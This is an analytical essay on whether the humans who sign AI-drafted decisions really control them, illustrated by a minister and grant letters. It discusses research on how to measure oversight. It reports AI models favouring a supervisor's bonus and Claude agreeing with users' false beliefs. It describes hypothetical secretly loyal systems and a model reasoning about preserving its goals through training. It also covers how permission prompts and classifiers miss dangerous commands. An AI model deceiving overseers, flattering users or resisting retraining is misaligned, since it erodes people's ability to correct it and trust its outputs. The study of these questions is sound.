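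These judgments matter in practice, because courts often rely on common-sense ideas of causation and a minister who works with an AI system may get much of the blame for its mistakes, but they are poor evidence of control. When Brown ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses were about as unlikely without Brown as without the AI system (24 and 22 out of 100), yet they rated Brown 20 points higher as a cause, so their causal ratings measured something other than how much the outcome depended on each party. And if people blame the human because they assume the human is in charge, the blame is not evidence that they are right. Carro and Lagnado, who did not measure perceived control directly, warn that people may believe they control technologies that are in practice beyond their influence.

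### The developer as a third party

The minister is only one source of the drafting system's standard for a good grant. If its developers trained it on past awards that reviewers had praised, it may interpret "improve the programme" as making more awards like those. The minister and the system could then appear to be setting the goals, even though the developers had already set many of them.

Developers may also shape goals further ahead than they intend. OpenAI says it plans no more than three months ahead when it writes its published rules for how its models should behave. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that such rules will still have a large influence on later and more powerful models. If so, today's developers will influence grants made years from now but won't control them, because they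 set no goals for those grants.

Some goals may not come from anyone's instructions. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight AI models whether a fictional company should cut spending on things like research. The models could see that the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached a target. The models recommended larger cuts when the forecast just missed the target than when it just cleared it. The difference was 8.1 percentage points when they reported to the chief executive and 4.3 points when they reported to an outside auditor.

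That difference of 3.8 points is weak evidence (p = 0.065), and three of the eight models showed no significant increase when they reported to the chief executive. A follow-up with four models gave a clearer result, with an increase of 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's supervisor and 4.2 when it went to another executive. Nobody had told the models to pursue the bonus, and their instructions asked for objective advice. All the models tested were well behind the best models of late 2026, which may behave differently. But a drafting system with the same tendency might favour marginal constituencies because its minister faces an election. The minister would then benefit from a goal that neither the minister nor the developers had deliberately set.

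Secret loyalties are the clearest case of a goal with a hidden origin. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) uses the term for AI systems that appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. An executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to create such a system, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary might also do it. An executive who had replaced human developers with obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, and that generation could do the same to its successors. In 2025, Forethought thought developers could train AI systems to deceive only in basic ways that were easy to discover. It expected later versions to be much harder to detect, especially for auditors whose own AI was weaker than the company's.

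Suppose an executive at the company that built the drafting system has secretly made it favour a friend's projects. The system drafts 990 letters as the minister wants and uses the other 10 to fund the friend. The minister gets the preferred result 99% of the time and may reject any draft. The intervention test could miss the problem too, because nobody would think to change the executive's preferences and see whether the drafts changed. Asking where the system's goals came from would help the ministry decide whose preferences to test.

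Developers can also lose control of goals they did set. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report an early sign of how this might happen. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In transcripts of routine tests, they found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape future models through training. For example, it sometimes took into account that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later when deciding what to do. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and it appeared in tests that never mentioned training. The model seemed to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted.

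These goals probably came from training, and Højmark and Newman guess that the reasoning developed as the model tried to work out during training what would earn a reward. But a model can be wrong about what its developers want. OpenAI describes how a model may recognise a safety test and still wrongly conclude that it should follow every instruction to score well. If a model protected a mistaken goal like that, its developers would have caused the goal without choosing it.

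Even a correct guess could become a problem if the developers changed their minds. If a model kept last year's goals despite this year's training, the developers would have set those goals but could no longer reset them, so they would fail one of Chin and colleagues' requirements for control. A model that occasionally reasons about its training is still far from successfully resisting it, but Højmark and Newman warn that similar reasoning could also preserve goals the developers never wanted.

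### Where do human goals come from?

If the goals a developer instils in an AI system don't count as the system's own, the minister's goals may not count as the minister's own either. The wish to help villages may have come from a rural childhood, a political party or a persuasive teacher. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that people's goals rest partly on values they may never have consciously chosen. If control always belonged to whoever a goal came from, it would pass from the minister to the teacher, then to whoever influenced the teacher, and so on without end.

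The philosopher Derk Pereboom uses a similar chain to argue that nobody is responsible for their actions, in the sense of deserving blame, if earlier causes determine everything they do. In each of four cases, a man called Plum murders someone for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists steer Plum's reasoning by remote control. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his family and community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist. In the last, he is an ordinary person in a world where physical causes determine everything. In all four cases, Plum endorses his desire to kill and can respond to reasons. Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible, so he is not responsible in the last case either.

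Compatibilists think that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine what they do. In one of their two main replies, Michael McKenna reverses the argument. He argues that it isn't obvious that the ordinary Plum lacks responsibility, so if the cases are alike, it isn't obvious that the remote-controlled Plum lacks it either. Harry Frankfurt took a similar view, holding that responsibility depends on whether people identify with their desires, however they came to have them.

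Other compatibilists look for a difference between the cases. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza say that people must have made the process behind their actions their own, which remote control seems to prevent. Their requirement works less well against the second case, because a programmer could presumably give Plum the same sense of himself as an agent that an ordinary upbringing would.

Control is easier to settle than responsibility here, because one can ask who could give Plum a different goal and reliably get the result they wanted. In the first case, the neuroscientists could do this until the moment of the murder. In the second, they could do it only when they programmed him, and only if they could predict what he would later do. Plum's family influenced him but probably had no particular murder in mind, and physical causes have no goals, so control over Plum doesn't go back nearly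 as far as the causes of his actions, which may go back forever.

Control of a goal depends more on who can still change it than on who first suggested it or whether the minister now endorses it. A minister who has been successfully manipulated will endorse the goal sincerely, and a teacher who inspired the minister 40 years ago has no say over the grants today. If the developers could get the minister to champion opera by next December by rewriting the briefings, they control what the minister wants, however sincerely the minister wants it. If the minister would check the new briefings against other evidence and go on funding libraries, the minister controls the goal, even if the developers first suggested it.

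## Who controls the information?

Under the information test, control belongs to whoever determines what the decision-maker knows when choosing. A minister who has settled goals and can refuse any grant can still fund the wrong villages if nobody mentions the ones that fit those goals better. If the minister reads only the AI system's summaries, control may belong to the system or to whoever decided what the summaries should include.

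### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may follow the chief executive, who may approve whatever the divisions propose. As in Weber's account of bureaucracy, the gap comes from unequal knowledge. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but has little reason to if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

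To see how the model works, suppose the minister has 100 grants to award. Several projects compete for each grant, and they look alike until someone investigates. Only two are worth considering. Exactly one of these serves the minister's goals, and exactly one, possibly the same one, serves the system's goals. The probability that the same project serves both is α, which measures how closely their goals agree. The remaining projects are so bad that making no award is better than picking a project at random.

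The minister and the system investigate separately. For each grant, the minister has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The system has probability e of learning the same, and if it does, it recommends the project it favours. An informed minister picks the best project whatever the system recommends. An uninformed minister accepts the recommendation, because the recommended project may serve the minister's goals and won't be one of the disastrous ones. If neither is informed, nobody gets the grant.

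Suppose the minister is informed about a grant with probability E = 0.2 and the system with probability e = 0.9. The minister then decides 20% of the grants, and the system in effect decides (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 72%. Nobody is informed about the other 8%. So the minister has formal authority over all 100 grants but real authority over only 20.

The minister can still be better off with the system. If α is 0.5, half of the system's 72 choices are the ones the minister would have made, so the minister gets the preferred project 20 + 36 = 56 times, compared with 20 times without the system. In the model, the minister gains from the system's advice whenever α is above zero.

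But the minister has to know α. Suppose a minister starts reading less because the system seems to share their goals, and now learns enough to decide only 20 grants, down from 40. If α is really 0.1, the minister gets the preferred project only about 27 times instead of 40.

A good system also gives the minister less reason to read the files. The value of being informed about a grant is proportional to 1 − αe, the difference between choosing the best project and relying on the system. When e is 0.9, that difference is 0.55 if α is 0.5, but only 0.19 if α is 0.9. A better informed and more trustworthy system is therefore likely to have more real authority.

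The system may even do better by keeping the minister uninformed. An uninformed minister lets it have its favoured project 90% of the time, while an informed one picks that project only when their goals agree, which is 50% of the time if α is 0.5. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate in this position will withhold information that would help the superior investigate. The minister might learn more by giving up the right to overrule the system, because the system would then lose nothing if the minister were well informed.

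Several other things shift real authority to subordinates even when the superior keeps the right to decide:

- An overloaded superior has less time for each decision. The minister with 1,000 files is an example.
- Urgency makes waiting for more information costly. If the superior trusts the subordinate enough, it may be best to approve without checking at all.
- With several superiors, each may leave the checking to the others. If they disagree, the subordinate may play them off against each other, although disagreement can also lead each of them to check more carefully.
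- Paying a subordinate for good results encourages the subordinate to investigate more and the superior to check less.

A superior may also choose not to overrule a subordinate on minor matters, to encourage initiative. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping because the superior knows enough to overrule the subordinate. They suggest that one way to find out who has real authority is to see whom people try to win over. If applicants stop inviting the minister to visit and start paying consultants to word their applications for the software, the software probably makes the decisions.

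### Steering without lies

A party that cannot hide or distort anything can still steer a decision by choosing which evidence to collect. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. Because the judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, he convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

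The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts the 30% who are guilty if the investigation is perfect. But the prosecutor decides whom to question and which tests to run, and the design that gets the most convictions incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The results for 100 defendants are as follows.

| Result | Guilty | Innocent | What the judge does |
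|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 30 | 30 | Convicts all 60 |
| Clearing | 0 | 40 | Acquits all 40 |

Half of the defendants with an incriminating result are guilty, which is just enough for a conviction. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent. The judge also knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions, and that every reported result is true.

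A rational judge's beliefs must still average 30%, and they do, since 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. The prosecutor gains by making the judge only as confident as a conviction requires. This doesn't help the judge, who reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, as often as by acquitting everyone.

The drafting system could do the same with robotics clubs. Suppose 30 of 100 clubs deserve a grant, and the minister funds any club that is at least as likely as not to deserve one. The system truthfully reports which clubs have a waiting list. All 30 deserving clubs have one, but so do 30 of the others, so the minister funds 60. Attendance records might have separated the two groups perfectly, but the system never requested them. Control over information adds to the power to make proposals. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) finds that a proposer facing a veto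 can gain from choosing what the other side learns, particularly when their aims are far apart.

The result depends on the prosecutor knowing what the judge believes beforehand. If the judge thought that 20% of defendants were guilty, the same incriminating finding would raise the probability of guilt to only 37%, and the judge would convict nobody. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors designed their investigations perfectly, half of those convicted were guilty and everyone acquitted was innocent, so 20% of defendants are guilty. But if the judge convicted only when certain, and each acquitted defendant was almost 50% likely to be guilty, almost 70% of defendants could be guilty. An AI system that has only a record of which grants a minister approved would face a similar difficulty.

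The prosecutor is also the judge's only source of information. Suppose the judge can order a second test that clears half of the innocent defendants and none of the guilty ones. It would clear 15 of the 30 innocent people with incriminating results, reducing convictions from 60 to 45. But a prosecutor who expected this could design a looser investigation that incriminated 60 innocent people instead of 30. The second test would clear 30 of them, and the judge would still convict 60 defendants. To keep convictions below 60 however the prosecutor responded, the second test would have to clear more than 40 of the 70 innocent defendants.

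Finally, the prosecutor must commit to the investigation and report its results. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that American prosecutors have a legal duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and that medical journals require researchers to register trials in advance. They prove that a persuader without this commitment can never gain more and may gain less, since a judge has reason to distrust someone who could have hidden inconvenient results. Software with fixed criteria may satisfy this condition better than an official who reads a file and then decides what to leave out.

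To decide how much weight to give each result, though, the judge must know how the investigation works. A rational judge who knows this never does worse on average by listening to the results than by ignoring them. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman in the humanities grants case, lacked this protection because he didn't know that DOGE had used ChatGPT.

### Evidence from AI systems

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that an AI system was distorting people's beliefs and choices. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. The team analysed 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude over one week in December 2025, using Clio, a tool for finding patterns in conversations without researchers reading them. One Claude model filtered out conversations in which the question hardly arose, such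 as routine coding, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-point scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one point of a human's, but on such a short scale that leaves room for considerable error.

They rated the potential for three kinds of distortion. Reality distortion concerns beliefs, as when Claude confirms a user's theory that colleagues are spying on them. In value judgment distortion, the user hands over a moral judgment, for example by asking Claude to decide whether a partner is "toxic". In action distortion, the user hands over a personal decision or action, for example by sending an ex-partner a message that Claude wrote.

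Anthropic estimates that severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

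These figures measure potential because a transcript seldom shows what the user really values or does next. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to a doctor, who controls both the prescription and much of what the patient knows about the illness. The doctor could mislead the patient, but usually doesn't. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. In some of the latter, users sent a message Claude had written and then regretted it. They found no actual value judgment distortion. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

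In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Conversations with signs that users' value judgments or actions had actually been distorted were rated below average, but people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. A minister's satisfaction with the system's briefings is therefore poor evidence that they are accurate. Moderate and severe potential for distortion also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not establish why.

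Users usually asked for Claude's verdict, and the most common cause of reality distortion was Claude agreeing with what they already believed. Claude rarely made things up. Its behavior was not much like the prosecutor's. A minister who asks such a system whether robotics clubs are the best use of the money may hear their own opinion repeated and mistake it for a second opinion. The minister could then lose control of the grants without the system gaining any.

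AI systems can also narrow a decision by never recommending some options. This gives them a kind of agenda control, the power to choose which options a decision-maker sees. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested this with 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or halt production to find the source. Each dilemma had one option that matched the values AI developers train into their models (here, halting production) and one that served the company's other goals. Park then mentioned shareholder pressure, a financial crisis or strong competition, and checked whether the model's usual recommendation switched to the second option.

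The clearest comparison is between a small Llama model before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. It switched in 20 of 30 cases before the training and 5 of 57 afterwards. A small GPT model switched in 15 of 60 cases and a small Claude model in 1 of 60. In a second experiment, the two versions of the Llama model ranked the interests of five groups in decisions such as where to cut costs. The version without the training put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers 8%, while the trained version put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers 42%. The trained version's rankings were almost as unequal, so the training had mostly changed which groups the model favoured.

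Park calls the result "stacked delegation". A company delegates judgment to a system, but the developer has already limited which judgments the system will make, and the company can't change those limits by rewording its requests.

The experiment probably overstates how much useful flexibility the training removed. In the dilemmas where the untrained Llama model leaned towards the developers' values, it chose the option matching those values only 58% of the time on average, so slight pressure could reverse its choice. A good human adviser might also refuse to switch, because the threat of bankruptcy doesn't make contaminated food any safer. The models were also small and the prompts short. Still, a minister who doesn't know that the system would never recommend closing a library may take the lack of such a recommendation as evidence that no library should close. Park recommends that organisations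 test for such limits before they buy a system, and again after each update.

### Reliance and loss of control

Everyone relies on information from other people. Judges depend on witnesses, patients depend on doctors, and ministers relied on civil servants' summaries when signing letters long before software could write those summaries. Supplying the decisive fact is not enough for control. If it were, a clerk who told the minister that a grant applicant had died would be in control of that grant.

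The clerk would report the death whoever the minister wanted to fund, so the clerk isn't in control. A weather forecaster may determine what a farmer plants, but has no favourite crop and would make the same forecast for a different farmer. The system that reports on waiting lists is different, because it would have looked for other evidence if it had favoured libraries. The intervention test can detect this. If the ministry changes only the system's aims, and the briefings and grants change as a result, then the system, or whoever set its aims, has some control over the grants through the information it provides.

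A supplier with aims of its own may still be informative. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist decides whether to pay for a study that a politician will read. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of the best policy for society and a fixed policy that suits the lobbyist's clients. If society's best policy has more than half the weight, the lobbyist does best to pay for a study that reveals everything. If it has less than half, the lobbyist does best to pay for no study. This is true however extreme the fixed policy is. How much a minister in the politician's position can learn therefore depends on how far the supplier's aims vary with the facts.

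A supplier with no aims can also leave the minister without control if its information is wrong. Independent sources help against both bias and error, but a civil servant who has read only the system's summary adds little to it, and so does a second chatbot built on the same model. Park cites research by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole on rival advocates, who each present selective evidence but have a reason to challenge the other's. The ministry could apply this by having one system argue for libraries and a different one argue for clubs.

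The minister must also be able to check what the sources report. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that human approval is substantive only if the person approving can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation. Explanations and confidence scores are not enough, since they have not reliably improved how well people and AI systems perform together.

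A minister can check the system's summaries without reading every file. If the system has slanted 50 of its 1,000 summaries, a minister who compares a random 100 with the original files will almost certainly find at least one slanted summary. If it has slanted only 10, there is a 35% chance that the same check will find none. In both cases, the minister needs files that did not come through the system and the skill to judge them.

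Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill doesn't necessarily disempower people, since those who use GPS don't need to navigate by the stars. But a minister who has forgotten how to assess an application can no longer tell whether the system's summaries are slanted.

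## What do approval and override rates show?

A ministry that wanted to know whether anyone was really checking an AI system's drafts would probably start with the override rate, the share of the system's proposals that a human rejects or changes. The rate is easy to calculate from records the software already keeps, and an extreme figure looks suspicious. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Supervisor, says auditors should examine how far staff rely uncritically on a system. Its example is VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence in Spain. An audit found that police officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases.

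The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, took a similar view in 2019. It wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have assessed its output, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019). The regulator was right not to object to agreement alone, because a reviewer of an excellent system should agree with it nearly all the time.

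### Two reviewers who approve 97%

Suppose 30 of the ministry's 1,000 drafts are bad, meaning the minister would reject them after reading the whole file. A careful reviewer rejects 27 of the bad drafts and, by mistake, 3 good ones. A careless reviewer rejects 30 drafts at random, of which on average about 1 is bad. Both approve 97% of the drafts. A third reviewer is just as careless but wants to look independent, and rejects 300 at random.

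The hit rate is the share of bad drafts that a reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of good drafts that the reviewer rejects.

| | Careful | Careless, 30 rejections | Careless, 300 rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3% | 3% | 30% |
| Hit rate | 90% | 3% | 30% |
| False alarm rate | 0.3% | 3% | 30% |
| Bad drafts approved | 3 | about 29 | about 21 |

The gap between a reviewer's hit rate (the share of bad drafts they reject) and false alarm rate (the share of good drafts they reject) shows whether they can tell good drafts from bad ones. If they reject at random, the two rates are equal, however many drafts they reject. The override rate combines the two rates into one number, bH + (1 − b)F, where b is the share of drafts that are bad, H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate. An auditor who knows that the override rate is 3% and that 3% of the drafts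 are bad still can't work out H. Out of 1,000 drafts, the reviewer may have rejected all 30 bad ones, or 30 good ones and none of the bad.

The override rate is more informative when bad drafts are common. If 200 of the 1,000 drafts were bad, a reviewer who rejected only 30 could have caught at most 15% of them. But the ministry would need other evidence to know that 200 were bad. The override rate can also fall because the system improves. If only 3 drafts in 1,000 were bad, the careful reviewer's override rate would drop to about 0.6%. It would also drop if the system learned to avoid proposals that the reviewer would reject.

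The ministry could measure the hit rate by mixing 20 drafts it knows to be bad with the real ones and holding back any the reviewer approves. The careful reviewer should catch about 18 of the 20, and the careless one who rejects 3% should catch one at most. Twenty planted drafts are enough to tell these two apart but not to compare two good reviewers, since the 95% confidence interval for 18 out of 20 runs from about 70% to 97%. The ministry would also have to count rejections of drafts it knows to be good, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

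Planted errors test only whether a reviewer catches the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. A reviewer may notice an award to a village that doesn't exist and still miss a slanted summary. The score also depends on who decides what counts as an error. If the software's supplier writes the planted drafts, a high score shows that the reviewer enforces the supplier's standards, which may differ from the minister's.

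### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic ran a test of this kind on users of Claude Code, its programming tool. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file, which made the user a gate in the sense described earlier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gave the figure as 97%.

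Many users may well approve by reflex, as Anthropic infers. But most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and an attentive user would approve those too. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less attentive or that the models proposed fewer bad commands. The mix of prompts may also have changed, because by June almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt.

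When Claude presents a plan for approval before starting work, users reject 39% of the plans, but they reject almost no commands. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that much of the oversight happened early, when developers configured an agent or worked out a plan with it, which helps explain the difference. Users may therefore have a lot of control over what the software is for and little over the individual steps. But the 39% has the same weakness as the 97%, since nobody knows how many of the plans were bad.

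Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Auto mode, in which a classifier (an AI model that judges each command) replaces the prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

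The testers caught only 6 commands that the classifier missed. Putting a tester behind the classifier would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, and 110 dangerous commands would have got past both. On these figures, a human who approves each command adds very little protection to the classifier.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it built the classifier and wants customers to let Claude work longer without interruption. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own projects. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands. If they also rejected 13.6% of those, they did no better than chance.

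Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In March, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

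In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. This changes who controls what runs, because Anthropic wrote the classifier's default rules. Users can set their own limits in advance by editing those rules, but otherwise Anthropic decides which commands are too dangerous to run.

### Judges and risk scores

Some evidence comes from court decisions, which have real consequences. Many American judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for example, uses age and criminal record to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime, and comes with a recommendation on bail.

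In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomly varied whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw the PSA. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge didn't. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so the 75.5% rate doesn't show that the software was making three-quarters of the decisions. Barry would call the rest of the agreement luck, because the judge and the software usually favoured the same outcome.

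*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges were much harsher than the PSA recommended. When they didn't see the score, they required cash bail in about 80% of the cases where the PSA recommended release. When they saw it, they still did so in about 72%.

The largest study of whether overrides improve decisions is Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), which examined whether bail judges in a mid-Atlantic US city did better than the city's algorithm. The table compares how often judges in all three places went against the recommendations they saw. The city's figures come from *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

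| Place | Overrode advice to release | Overrode advice to require bail or detain |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, Wisconsin | 11% | 48% |
| Four Utah counties | 72% | 16% |
| Mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% |

These judges did not simply follow the algorithm, but it is harder to tell whether their overrides did any good. A strict judge may release only defendants who are obviously safe, so a low rate of missed court dates and new arrests may reflect strictness rather than skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, which was possible because cases went to strict and lenient judges more or less at random.

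About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by deciding at random. On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and seem to have made better use of facts it lacked, such as a defendant's mental health or ability to pay.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, so an auditor with only those rates could not have told them apart. The auditor would have learned more from how the judges reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges, but not the better ones, released fewer of the unrelated defendants who came before them next.

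In the Wisconsin trial, by contrast, seeing the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Following it automatically would probably have made them worse, mainly by requiring bail from people who would have caused no trouble. Whether a judge should override a score often depends on the score and the judge.

Frequent overrides can also introduce bias. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Kentucky judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and that a reform meant to reduce the use of bail increased racial disparities in release. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) finds that judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release people, which inflated detention rates. A ministry that set its reviewers a minimum number of rejections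 could cause similar harm, because the reviewers would have to find applicants to reject.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, with no sign of over-reliance. But in a natural experiment, Albright found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Judges who follow such a recommendation may expect less blame if the defendant commits a crime, so the recommendation could change their decision without changing their view of the defendant.

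### What the law asks for

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid the article by having an employee sign each decision. In that case, a lender had turned down an applicant with a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied a number. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had already found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

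Under the SCHUFA ruling, as in the intervention test, how much the outcome depends on the score matters more than who signs the decision. A high rate of agreement is some evidence of dependence, but the Wisconsin judge's decisions often matched scores the judge had never seen. Changing the score and checking whether the lender's decision changed would provide better evidence.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* explains that, under the UK's recently reformed rules, a decision is not solely automated if it has meaningful human involvement. The ICO had already said in 2019 that reviewers must weigh up each recommendation and have the "authority and competence" to go against it. Its more recent findings on recruitment show how involvement can vary within a single process. A hiring manager may study the successful candidate's answers and score, then reject another candidate with one click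 because the software gave them a low score. An average for the whole process would hide this difference.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to build a high-risk system so that an overseer can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It also requires providers to help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, but it doesn't prescribe an override rate.

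These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Legislators postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. *Automation bias in the AI Act* questions whether anyone can enforce the duty to make overseers aware of this bias. It also argues that a focus on providers neglects other causes, including the setting in which people use the system. For example, a provider could build a perfect override button, but the ministry using it might give its staff only 20 seconds per file.

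### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective at reducing risks if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the overseer can really change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work fails this condition.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and choose a remedy.
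- Self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it through. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars may find the work so dull that their mind inevitably wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risks.

The careless reviewer with the 97% approval rate could be failing any of the last three conditions, and each failure needs a different remedy. Training helps a reviewer who can't recognise a bad budget, but not one who is exhausted after 50 prompts. Sterz and colleagues think that the first three conditions are enough for moral responsibility. A reviewer who could easily stop a bad award, but approves it to please a manager, is therefore morally responsible for it but is not an effective overseer.

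Employers can influence those intentions. The European Union's guide describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending received advice from either a fair or an unfair AI system. They were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

### What to measure besides the rate

Time per case is the easiest measure to add to approval and override rates. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. If a grant file takes two hours to read and the reviewer approves it in 15 seconds, the reviewer hasn't read it. A long time is much weaker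 evidence that the reviewer did read it, because the file may just have been open on the screen.

The ministry could also ask for reasons for both approvals and rejections, and compare a sample of them with the files. Reasons that would fit any application or that repeat the software's summary are a bad sign. Having the reviewer decide a sample of cases before seeing the drafts would reveal hidden conflicts and might also improve the decisions. In experiments on a legal task, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found that people judged more accurately when they decided before receiving incorrect AI advice than when they decided afterwards.

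Planted errors should appear at different times of day and at different points in a long session because, judging by Anthropic's testers, a reviewer who does well at 9 a.m. may catch very little after the fiftieth draft.

Finally, the ministry could see how reviewers respond when the stakes change. Suppose that holding back a good letter costs £100 in delay and sending a bad one wastes £900. A reviewer who weighs these costs should reject a draft when the chance that it is bad exceeds 10%, because 0.1 × £900 = 0.9 × £100. If a bad letter would waste £9,900, the threshold falls to 1%. Even though the drafts are no worse, this reviewer should then reject more of them, or at least spend longer on the doubtful ones, while a reviewer who approves by reflex will carry on as usual.

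The stakes have to be those of the grant, though, not the reviewer's own risk of blame. Albright's judges may have been responding to that risk, and a reviewer who becomes stricter only when an auditor is due may be doing the same.

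## Can control be observed when each side anticipates the other?

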